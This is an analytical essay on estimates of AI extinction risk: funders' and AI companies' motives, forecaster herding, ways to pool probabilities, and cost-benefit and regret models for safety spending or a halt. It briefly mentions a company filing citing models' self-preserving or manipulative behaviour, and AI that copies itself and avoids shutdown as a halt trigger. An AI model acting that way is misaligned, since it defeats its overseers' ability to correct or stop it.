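An official who publishes 5% will have to explain why the government isn't spending far more on prevention, while one who publishes 0.01% may look careless after the next AI accident. Publishing no figure avoids both problems. Officials also have less personal reason to prepare for extinction than for a pandemic or a blackout, because no inquiry would follow extinction. These incentives may partly explain why government risk assessments contain so little about extinction, but officials give reasons of evidence and planning, which should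 be judged on their merits.

Insurers may profit from fear of a risk they cover. When Lloyd's warned that insurance would pay for very little of the damage from a major cyber attack, it was also making a case for buying more insurance. Insurers still have some reason to be accurate, because one that overestimates a risk loses customers to cheaper rivals and one that underestimates it loses money on claims. These pressures don't apply to estimates of extinction risk, because nobody can sell cover against extinction.

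### Who funds RAND and the Forecasting Research Institute

RAND's *How We're Funded* lists revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year. US federal agencies supplied about 71% of it, including $58.3 million from the Department of Homeland Security, which commissioned the 2024 assessment for Congress. Private companies supplied only $2.9 million.

Philanthropy pays for much of RAND's work on AI policy. A major donor is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which advises the Good Ventures foundation on its grants. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, saying that the past work of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had impressed it. It gave another $10.5 million in October 2023. Matheny could spend both gifts as he chose, and he put a later $6 million from Open Philanthropy into RAND's Technology and Security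 Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records $2.5 million in May 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists $10 million over three years from September 2025 for work that includes testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

Those five gifts add up to $34.5 million, although some of the money went to broader projects, such as a centre for research on China. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a summary of tax filings, lists $39.3 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024 alone. That is a lot for AI policy research, but the yearly average is only about 4% of RAND's 2025 revenue. RAND's recent donors also include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent supporter of AI safety research, and the insurers State Farm and Liberty Mutual. None of these records links a gift to the 2025 study of whether AI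 could kill everyone.

As safeguards, RAND publishes its accounts and the names of funders who gave at least $100,000. The names help outsiders look for bias. RAND also says its research is "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias", whoever pays, but that is only an assurance. A donor who lets Matheny decide how to spend a gift has less control over any single study than one who commissions it, though Matheny still has reason to keep the donor happy.

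The Forecasting Research Institute appears to depend more heavily on the same donor. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* describes two grants from February 2025, worth $10.08 million over three years, partly for research on estimating existential risks. It also lists a $75,000 prize for the report on the 2022 tournament and $150,000 for a project that brought together forecasters who disagree about AI. Open Philanthropy gave another $1.07 million for the institute's expert panel, and Murphy and colleagues name Craig Falls as another funder of that work. Open Philanthropy has also commissioned research from the institute to guide its own grants.

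The Forecasting Research Institute's *Advancing the science of forecasting for the public good* acknowledges funding from Coefficient Giving and other foundations. Neither that acknowledgement nor the funding note in Murphy and colleagues' paper mentions a rule to limit donors' influence. Publishing forecasts and scoring them later probably protects against that influence better than any such rule would, but only for questions whose answers become known.

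If this money distorts the results, it should push estimates of AI risk up, because Open Philanthropy files most of these grants under "potential risks from advanced AI". The results don't fit that pattern very well. RAND gave Congress no figure for AI, and Michael Vermeer, who led its extinction study, opposed shutting down AI development. The institute's tournament became known partly for the superforecasters' very low estimate, and Open Philanthropy recommended the prize after the institute had published that estimate.

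A donor can influence a field without changing any result, by paying for research on AI and not on other dangers. RAND and the institute use different methods, but the same donor funds them both, along with AI safety researchers, so the two are less independent of each other and of those researchers than they appear.

### The argument over AI companies' motives

AI company staff have a more obvious financial interest than anyone at RAND. When Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic spoke publicly about extinction in September 2026, the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies worth trillions of dollars need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could kill everyone. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence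 told Axios that such attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the meetings where a company pitches investors before a listing.

The companies' earlier behaviour made people more suspicious. In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) reports that both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares within a fortnight in June. In November, Wilkins (2026) extended this suspicion to an individual employee in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable”*. Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had given an alarming interview days before the share sale, and Wilkins pointed out that Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares.

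Employees' share ownership is well documented, but the claim that they exaggerate the danger to raise the price is only plausible, and it isn't clear that doing so would work. *Chamath Palihapitiya* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Palihapitiya, an investor, thought the warnings could cause Anthropic's share sale to fail. Suppose an employee owns $5 million in shares and a frightening post raises their price by 1%, a gain of $50,000. If the post also adds two percentage points to the chance of a government ban that would halve the shares' value, the expected loss is also $50,000. The sale went ahead in November, but that doesn't show whether the warnings helped.

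Several of the people who spoke out don't fit the theory that the warnings were marketing for a stock market listing. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". He may still own shares, but giving up his job would be a large sacrifice to make for publicity. Hubinger kept his job but said, according to Axios, that Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which could deter potential shareholders. Neel Nanda works for Google DeepMind, whose parent company has been publicly traded since 2004. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling a listing "ill-advised" that same month.

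The warnings are also older than the share sale. The open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in AI development, is evidence that people believed the warnings before they had shares to sell. Serazio cites it as a sign that the industry keeps repeating itself, but it supports that reading less well. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, says such fears helped motivate many founders of AI companies. This makes a sales campaign a less likely explanation for the warnings, but if a company attracts people who already fear AI, agreement among its staff isn't independent confirmation of the danger.

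Anthropic repeated the warning in its filing for the share sale. TechRadar quotes the wording in its headline, *Anthropic says AI may ‘pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity’*, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* (2026) adds that the filing mentions models developing self-preserving or manipulative behaviour. The filing tells us little about what the company's leaders believe, because companies list every serious risk they can think of in these documents in case shareholders sue over one they left out.

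People who dismiss the danger have financial interests too. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called talk of extinction "complete nonsense" (Direct Message News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'*, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to Anthropic and agreed to buy an estimated $10 billion of its shares (Condon, *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount*, 2026). A public panic that slowed AI development would cost Nvidia a great deal. Huang's financial interests are as much a reason to ignore him as Hubinger's shares are to ignore Hubinger.

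### Whether these pressures change forecasts

The best evidence comes from finance, where researchers can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened. *Experts' earning forecasts* looks for herding, where forecasters move their answers closer to one another's. It compares how much analysts disagreed about companies' future earnings with how wrong they were. If analysts work independently and share no bias, the two should be about the same size. But the error was about 7 times the disagreement for companies in the European Union, 10 times for large American companies in the S&P index, 20 times in Britain and Japan, and 40 times across all American companies.

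At a ratio of 10, analysts whose forecasts typically differ by $1 would typically miss the true figure by $10. *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* (2009) describes similar results from 17 years of earnings forecasts. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and about 10% of analysts moved away from the crowd instead of towards it.

*Experts' earning forecasts* rejects the idea that analysts agree simply because they are competent and have the same information, arguing that such large errors show the information was poor. This argument is fairly convincing but not conclusive, because an unexpected recession would make every forecast wrong in the same direction even if no analyst had copied another. The safer conclusion is that close agreement among experts is weak evidence that they are accurate.

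Analysts have a career reason to stay near the consensus. *A Peer-based Model of Fat-tailed Outcomes* (2013) cites a 2000 study in which inexperienced analysts were more likely than others to lose their jobs over bold forecasts. But it also cites a 1999 study of investment newsletters, in which the more reputable ones followed the consensus more closely. The inexperienced analysts may be protecting their jobs, and the reputable newsletters their reputations. *Critical Market Crashes* reports another finding from the newsletter study, that forecasters have a stronger incentive to follow the consensus when their own information is less precise, which matters for estimates of extinction.

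Economists model this by assuming that experts care about looking able as well as about being right. *Learning from Experts* (2008) reviews several such models. A very simple version shows why a question that never resolves is a special case. Let p be what a forecaster believes, c the consensus and x the figure they publish. Suppose that misstating their belief costs them a(x − p)² and standing out costs them b(x − c)². The total cost is lowest when

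x = (ap + bc)/(a + b)

Suppose a forecaster publishes an average of their own estimate and their group's, weighted by their incentive to report what they believe and their wish to fit in. If the two are equally strong, someone who believes the risk is 10% in a group that says 1% will publish 5.5%. For company earnings, the incentive to report what they believe is strong because the results come out within months and everyone can see who was wrong. For extinction, the only such incentive is the forecaster's own wish to be honest. If that is a quarter as strong as the wish to fit in, the published figure falls to 2.8%. A forecaster who enjoys attention has an incentive to stand out from the group instead, and would publish more than 10%.

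Existing forecasts about AI don't cluster as tightly as those of earnings analysts. The stalemate between specialists and superforecasters that Karger and colleagues reported from the 2022 tournament is strong evidence that the two groups didn't herd with each other, but members of each group could still have followed their own peers. In the institute's expert panel, whose members answer surveys separately, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between people and 49% to each person's own uncertainty. So the experts differ from each other about as much as their stated uncertainty would suggest.

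The panel also comes closest to testing whether employers influence forecasts. If working in the AI industry made people exaggerate what AI can do, they should expect faster progress than computer scientists, economists and policy specialists do. Murphy and colleagues found that the differences between these groups were small and rarely statistically significant. This is only partly reassuring, because the questions were about AI progress and its effects rather than extinction, and a typical survey included only about 60 people from industry, so a moderate bias could easily go unnoticed. The panel's median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who have far more money at stake than most of their staff. That gap isn't evidence that the company heads were exaggerating, since nearly everyone has underestimated AI progress so far.

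Researchers have studied funding bias most closely in medicine, where trials paid for by a drug's manufacturer favour the drug more often than other trials do. Sponsors can achieve this without falsifying data, for instance by comparing their drug with a weak alternative. A sponsor of forecasts could similarly influence the result through the choice of wording, participants or reference class, but nobody seems to have tested whether donors affect extinction estimates this way. The institute could start by asking its panel about extinction and publishing the answers grouped by employer and source of funding.

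### Why a motive doesn't refute a figure

Motives matter most when the only support for a figure is the word of whoever published it. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a personal opinion, so how much weight it deserves depends partly on whether he is honest and well informed. Estimates of the chance of a large asteroid impact come from counting asteroids. Such an estimate would be just as reliable if a company selling asteroid defences published it, as long as others could repeat the count.

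An institution's incentives are therefore a reason to check how it reached its figure. For these figures, checking the method has been far more useful than guessing at motives. The wording of the AI Impacts survey made a narrower danger look twice as likely as a broader one, and Lloyd's seems to have confused annual probabilities with five-year ones. Both problems would be just as serious if nobody involved had anything to gain. Checking the arithmetic also gave no sign that Stern's team had rigged its extinction rate.

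If Hubinger would have said "more than 10%" whatever the evidence, the figure is no reason to change an earlier estimate, whether that was 0.1% or 30%. A suspicious motive doesn't prove that the risk is negligible, just as Nvidia's investments don't prove that it is high.

Benthall, who is sceptical of the extinction warnings, sets a good example by admitting that he may benefit from fear of AI and then arguing about the substance. Many of the scenarios depend on facts from other fields, such as whether anyone could engineer a virus capable of killing everyone, and he thinks AI safety researchers haven't established those facts. Virologists could investigate that question without considering who has a financial interest in AI.

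## How decision-makers should weight the figures

A minister who has checked the method and motives behind each figure may still have estimates that differ tenfold or more. One option is to ignore them all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

### The case for giving them no weight

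Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they could reasonably accept, and that a probability estimate alone isn't one. To convince a sceptic, a forecaster can point to past cases, derive the estimate from a reliable theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

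Car insurers can estimate risk well from past cases, though their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they compare. AI has no similar set of past cases. Theory helps estimate the risk from asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky. The danger from AI depends on technological progress and how people govern it, and nobody has equations for either.

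The remaining figures rest on judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. These estimates differed at least a hundredfold, even after months of argument.

Track records normally help us decide which forecasters to believe, but they don't work for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a logarithmic score, it would take around 100 million forecasts before the more accurate forecaster had a 95% chance of a better score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

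That conclusion is too strong. The figure of 100 million applies when the forecasters answer different questions, because luck then outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough. A test that uses only rare events can be much shorter. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true chances are one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the forecaster's figures were right, the chance of that would be only 5%, so the exaggeration would be fairly obvious. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because a good record on rare storms or coups would be little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction from AI.

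They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons why the figures might be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict freedom has to prove the case. They advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

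### The replies

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people can sensibly give probabilities for one-off events. They object that the extinction estimates have too little evidence behind them. The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief, but this mostly doesn't address that objection.

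Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, notes in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that "negligible" is itself an estimate, only a vaguer one. Numbers also let people see how opinion changes. In the winter before Russia invaded Ukraine, news articles contradicted each other about whether it would. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion.

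Hickman also imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack followed by a one in a thousand chance of extinction already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. The mistake unintentionally supports Hickman's side, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

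The most damaging reply is a comment that a reader, Aryeh Englander, left on AI Snake Oil, the blog where the essay appeared. Englander asks how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can be so sure that restricting AI would probably increase it. Englander agrees that a policy should help if the danger is negligible, but says it should also help if the danger is high.

The essay gives good reasons not to base a drastic policy on one number. It doesn't justify ignoring the figures entirely, because a government that does so still has to act as though the risk were a certain size.

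### Preparing the figures

Before combining estimates, an analyst must make sure that they cover the same outcome, from the same cause, by the same date. A figure that doesn't match can still provide an upper or lower bound. For example, Ord's estimate of one in ten for existential catastrophe from AI is an upper bound for extinction from AI, and a 10% chance of extinction within ten years is a lower bound for any longer period. But neither figure belongs in an average of estimates of extinction by 2100.

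The analyst should then discard figures that come with no stated method. The method can be judgement rather than a mathematical model. The 2022 tournament relied on judgement, but its organisers published the questions, the procedure and the participants' reasons, and even Narayanan and Kapoor praise its transparency. BCA's "more than 50%" has no public explanation, so nobody outside the firm can check it. The analyst should leave discarded figures out entirely, because counting them as zero would lower the average.

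An estimate should count once, even if several sources repeat it. Oxera and Andrew Leigh, whose lecture is on the Australian Treasury's ministerial website, both took their figures from Ord, so the three sources represent one opinion. If an analyst averaged estimates of 0.38%, 3% and 10% but counted the 10% three times because it appeared in three documents, the average would rise from 4.5% to 6.7% without any new evidence.

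Some borrowed figures are hard to recognise. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study "transformative" AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. They split the risk into four probabilities: that such AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with ours from the start (p₃), and, if they don't, that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them (p₄). Then

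p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

In one row of Growiec and Prettner's table, p₁ is 0.2 and the others are 0.1, which gives 0.38%, exactly the superforecasters' figure. This agreement does not independently confirm the tournament's result, because Growiec and Prettner picked the inputs to match published estimates, and they call those inputs illustrations only.

### Two ways to pool

Suppose three estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 are left. Two are the tournament medians, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI specialists. The third is 10%, from an imaginary researcher who has published a full argument for it.

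The simplest way to combine the three figures is to average them, which gives 4.46%. The other common method uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three odds are 0.0038, 0.0309 and 0.1111. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives their geometric mean, 0.0236. Dividing that by 1.0236 converts it back to a probability of 2.3%.

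Averaging the probabilities is correct if you think exactly one estimate is right and have no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put the probability at 1% and 10%. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability is 5.5%, whereas averaging the log odds would give 3.2%.

Pooling the odds makes more sense if the forecasters all know roughly the same things and differ because judgement is imprecise. It also gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose researchers discover something that is ten times as likely if AI will kill everyone as if it won't. Each forecaster should multiply their odds by ten, which multiplies the pooled odds by ten as well. With an average of the probabilities, the order matters. If the three forecasters update first, their new average is 27%, but updating the old average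 directly gives 32%.

Pooling odds can give one tiny estimate too much influence. If the 0.38% estimate were one in a million instead, the average would fall only from 4.5% to 4.3%, but the pooled result would fall from 2.3% to 0.15%. A single forecast of zero would make the pooled result zero. Members of the public changed their answers by a factor of 600,000 when the institute showed them a list of rare events, so it would be unwise to rely on a method that depends so heavily on the smallest estimate.

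The average has the opposite weakness, since the 10% estimate accounts for three-quarters of it. It is probably still the better choice for extinction, because the participants who studied their disagreement most closely found that they differed about how the world works, which is more like having rival theories than like noise. An analyst should still publish both results alongside the three inputs.

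Neither formula knows whether the estimates are independent. If two of them rely on the same paper, they should share one vote:

| Assumption | Average | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| The 3% and 10% share a source | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| The 0.38% and 3% share a source | 5.8% | 3.4% |

Real estimates usually overlap only in part, so the right answer will be somewhere between the rows.

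### How much extra weight specialists deserve

In the tournament, the specialists predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between short-run accuracy and estimates of extinction. Hickman argues that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they dismiss AI as hype. That is a fair point about what AI can do, but the risk of extinction also depends on how people react to it.

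In Growiec and Prettner's formula, the specialists' record is mainly evidence about p₁, the chance that very capable AI arrives. The tournament shows roughly how much p₁ affects the extinction estimate. When the superforecasters had to assume that such AI would arrive by 2070, they raised their estimate from 0.38% to over 1.5%. The specialists' 3% had been eight times the superforecasters' estimate and was now at most about twice as high. The specialists would presumably have raised their figure too under the same assumption, so the remaining gap may be wider. Someone who trusts the specialists completely about the arrival of AI should therefore move well above 0.38%, but doesn't have to accept 3%.

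Specialists also know the most about whether people can control AI systems, because they run the experiments that outsiders mostly just read about. But they have never had to control a system far more capable than people, so nobody has a track record on p₃ or p₄.

It is harder to say who understands how societies will respond. Superforecasters have a good record of predicting elections and wars a year or two ahead. Historians and political scientists know how governments have handled other dangerous technologies, and emergency planners know what tends to go wrong in a crisis. Staff at AI companies know best how their employers behave under competition. Few people have more than one of these kinds of knowledge, which is a good reason to ask different groups about different steps.

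In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor advised readers to trust forecasting experts over AI experts, if they trusted anyone, because trained forecasters had done better in past studies. The tournament scores a year later were evidence against that advice for questions about AI progress, but it remains reasonable for questions about politics.

### When the weights hardly matter

For some decisions, all three inputs lead to the same answer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at around $10 million. This figure is based on what people will pay for small improvements in safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

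American GDP is about $86,000 a person (Gilson, 2026), so 1% of it is $860 a person. Dividing $860 by $10 million gives 0.000086. Spending 1% of GDP for one year is therefore worthwhile if it cuts each person's risk of death by about 0.009 percentage points.

| Risk of extinction | Share of the risk that $860 a person must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.38% | 2.3% |
| 3% | 0.29% |
| 10% | 0.09% |

A minister who thinks a year of well-chosen safety work could remove a fortieth of the risk should approve it under any of the three estimates, so the remaining question is whether the work would succeed. The weights given to the estimates matter more if the spending continues. To justify ten years of spending, the work would have to remove nearly a quarter of a 0.38% risk but less than a hundredth of a 10% risk.

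The calculation also assumes that the danger would come fairly soon. Jones counts only people who are already alive, and someone who is 40 today has fewer years to lose in 2050 than in 2030. In his full model the danger comes at the end of ten years, so he reduces the value of a life to $7.5 million.

The full model also includes diminishing returns. In the baseline case, half of the risk cannot be eliminated, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The best amount to spend each year for the decade is zero if the risk is 0.1%, 8.3% of GDP if it is 0.5%, 15.8% if it is 1%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. Solving Jones's equation for the three inputs, treated as risks over the next decade, gives about 5% of GDP for 0.38%, 27% for 3% and 40% for 10%. The weights therefore hardly affect whether to spend 1% of GDP, but they matter a great deal to the choice between 5% and 40%.

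The time horizon could reverse the result for the lowest input, 0.38%. If that risk were spread evenly until 2100, only about 0.05% would fall in the next decade, and optimal spending in the baseline model would be zero.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, which is where the figure of about 8% in Leigh's lecture comes from. In about a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

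Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists is decisive because the reward is infinite. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* accepts that people reason badly about infinities and very small probabilities. Jones's argument relies on neither. It gives no value to future generations and puts the same price on a life as a road safety programme does. A similar argument in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* requires only a 1% chance that people will build something within a decade that humanity might not survive.

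A reader commenting on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) objects that spending $100 billion a year might do harm, since people who work on AI risk often accuse each other of making it worse. Jones's model allows for spending to be nearly useless, but not for it to increase the risk. If there is a real chance that it would, no estimate of the probability of extinction can show that the programme is worthwhile.

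### Whether to halt development

Halting AI is a different kind of decision, because it would mean giving up so much. Leigh compares a technology with huge benefits and a small chance of causing human extinction to a bridge that halves everyone's journey but might collapse with all of them on it.

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) considers AI that makes people much richer but might kill everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are, accepting a one in three chance of extinction can be worthwhile. Jones explains in later slides that if the benefit fades faster, the limit is 2% or less, because growth can add only so much to a life that is already good and that extinction would end.

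With a limit of 2%, the recommendation depends on how the estimates are weighted. A government would go ahead if it accepted the 0.38% estimate, but stop if it accepted the 3% or the 10%. Pooling the odds of all three gives 2.3%, just over the limit. But if the 3% and the 10% share a source and count as one estimate, the result is 1.5% and the recommendation changes. A decision about the future of a technology should not depend on the choice of averaging formula or on which forecasters had read the same paper.

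Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question. Their planner compares total welfare without an AI takeover, W₀, with welfare under well-behaved AI, W_A. If AI kills everyone immediately with probability p, and otherwise all goes well, the planner is indifferent when (1 − p)W_A = W₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

p = 1 − W₀/W_A

In one set of results, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and the planner discounts future welfare at 3%. Like μ in the British Treasury's formula, θ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When θ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit.

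| θ | Acceptable risk, as published | Acceptable risk with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 10% |

Growiec and Prettner consider a value of 1.5 realistic, which puts the highest acceptable risk at 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but the 0.0028 in their table is a fraction, not a percentage.) Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is above that limit.

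That result depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. The published figures imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which being alive is no better than being dead. With θ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth around 430 years of consumption. Jones's value of $10 million for the life of a person with forty years left makes it worth only 4.5 years of consumption. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with only this value changed to Jones's. The acceptable risk at θ = 1.5 rises about seventyfold, and even the 10% estimate would no longer justify giving up AI.

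This doesn't prove that 20% is an acceptable risk, because growth of 30% a year is a very optimistic reward and the model accounts for future generations only through the planner's discount rate. If growth rose only to 5%, the limit would be 8.5%, so a government that trusted the 10% estimate would stop and one that trusted the 3% estimate would continue. But a minister who saw only the published figure of 0.28% could easily think that economics had settled the question.

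Decision-makers considering a halt to AI development also need the probability of extinction if development continues, which forecasters do not usually give. An ordinary forecast for 2100 is somewhat too low for this purpose because it includes the chance that governments stop AI in time. But a halt in one country removes only part of the risk if others carry on. Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather continue than fall behind.

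### Planning without a single probability

Robust decision-making lets analysts choose a policy without settling on one probability. They list several policies, work out how each would perform in many different futures, and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them. A reader commenting on *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* recommends this method over ordinary probability estimates because it suits deep uncertainty. RAND similarly prefers measures that work across many scenarios, and Narayanan and Kapoor give similar advice.

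One version looks at regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available choice. Suppose that losing everyone would cost the equivalent of 120 years of GDP, roughly Jones's value for people now alive. A safety programme costs a tenth of a year's GDP and removes a quarter of the risk. A halt removes all of it but sacrifices benefits worth two years of GDP. The expected losses, in years of GDP, are:

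| Risk if development simply continues | Continue | Safety programme | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.46 | 0.44 | 2 |
| 3% | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 10% | 12 | 9.1 | 2 |

The greatest regret from continuing is 10 years of GDP, in the bottom row, where continuing costs 12 and a halt costs 2. The greatest regret is 7.1 for the programme and about 1.6 for a halt. A planner who wants to minimise the greatest regret would choose the halt, without having to decide which row is right.

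This approach may let people who will never agree about the risk agree on a policy, and the table shows which disagreements matter. The approach also encourages plans that can change. A government might start with the programme and commit in advance to a halt if an AI system proves able to copy itself and avoid being switched off. That plan is much easier to defend than a permanent choice made today, but it fails if the danger arrives before the warning.

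But this method still depends on probabilities, because someone has to judge which rows are likely enough to include in the table. If the planner removes the 10% row as too far-fetched, the greatest regret falls to 0.8 for the programme and stays at about 1.6 for the halt, so the planner would choose the programme.

Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* describes a related problem it calls the "naming game", in which people can almost always name another unlikely disaster with enormous stakes. A planner who included every one of them would never finish, and would end up guarding against alien invasions. It is sensible to leave alien invasions out, but only because they are improbable.

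Defining "tolerable" also involves a judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible, which in practice means rejecting any policy that isn't worthwhile under the lowest estimate. That rule would exclude fire insurance, which is a waste of money if the house can't burn down. Minimising the greatest regret has the opposite bias, because the result usually depends on the highest estimate in the table.

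A more open approach is to calculate the risk levels at which the best policy changes. With these costs, the programme is better than continuing once the risk is above about 0.33%, and a halt is better than the programme above about 2.1%. Officials then don't have to agree on an exact figure, but they do have to say whether they think the risk is above or below 2.1% and defend that view in public.
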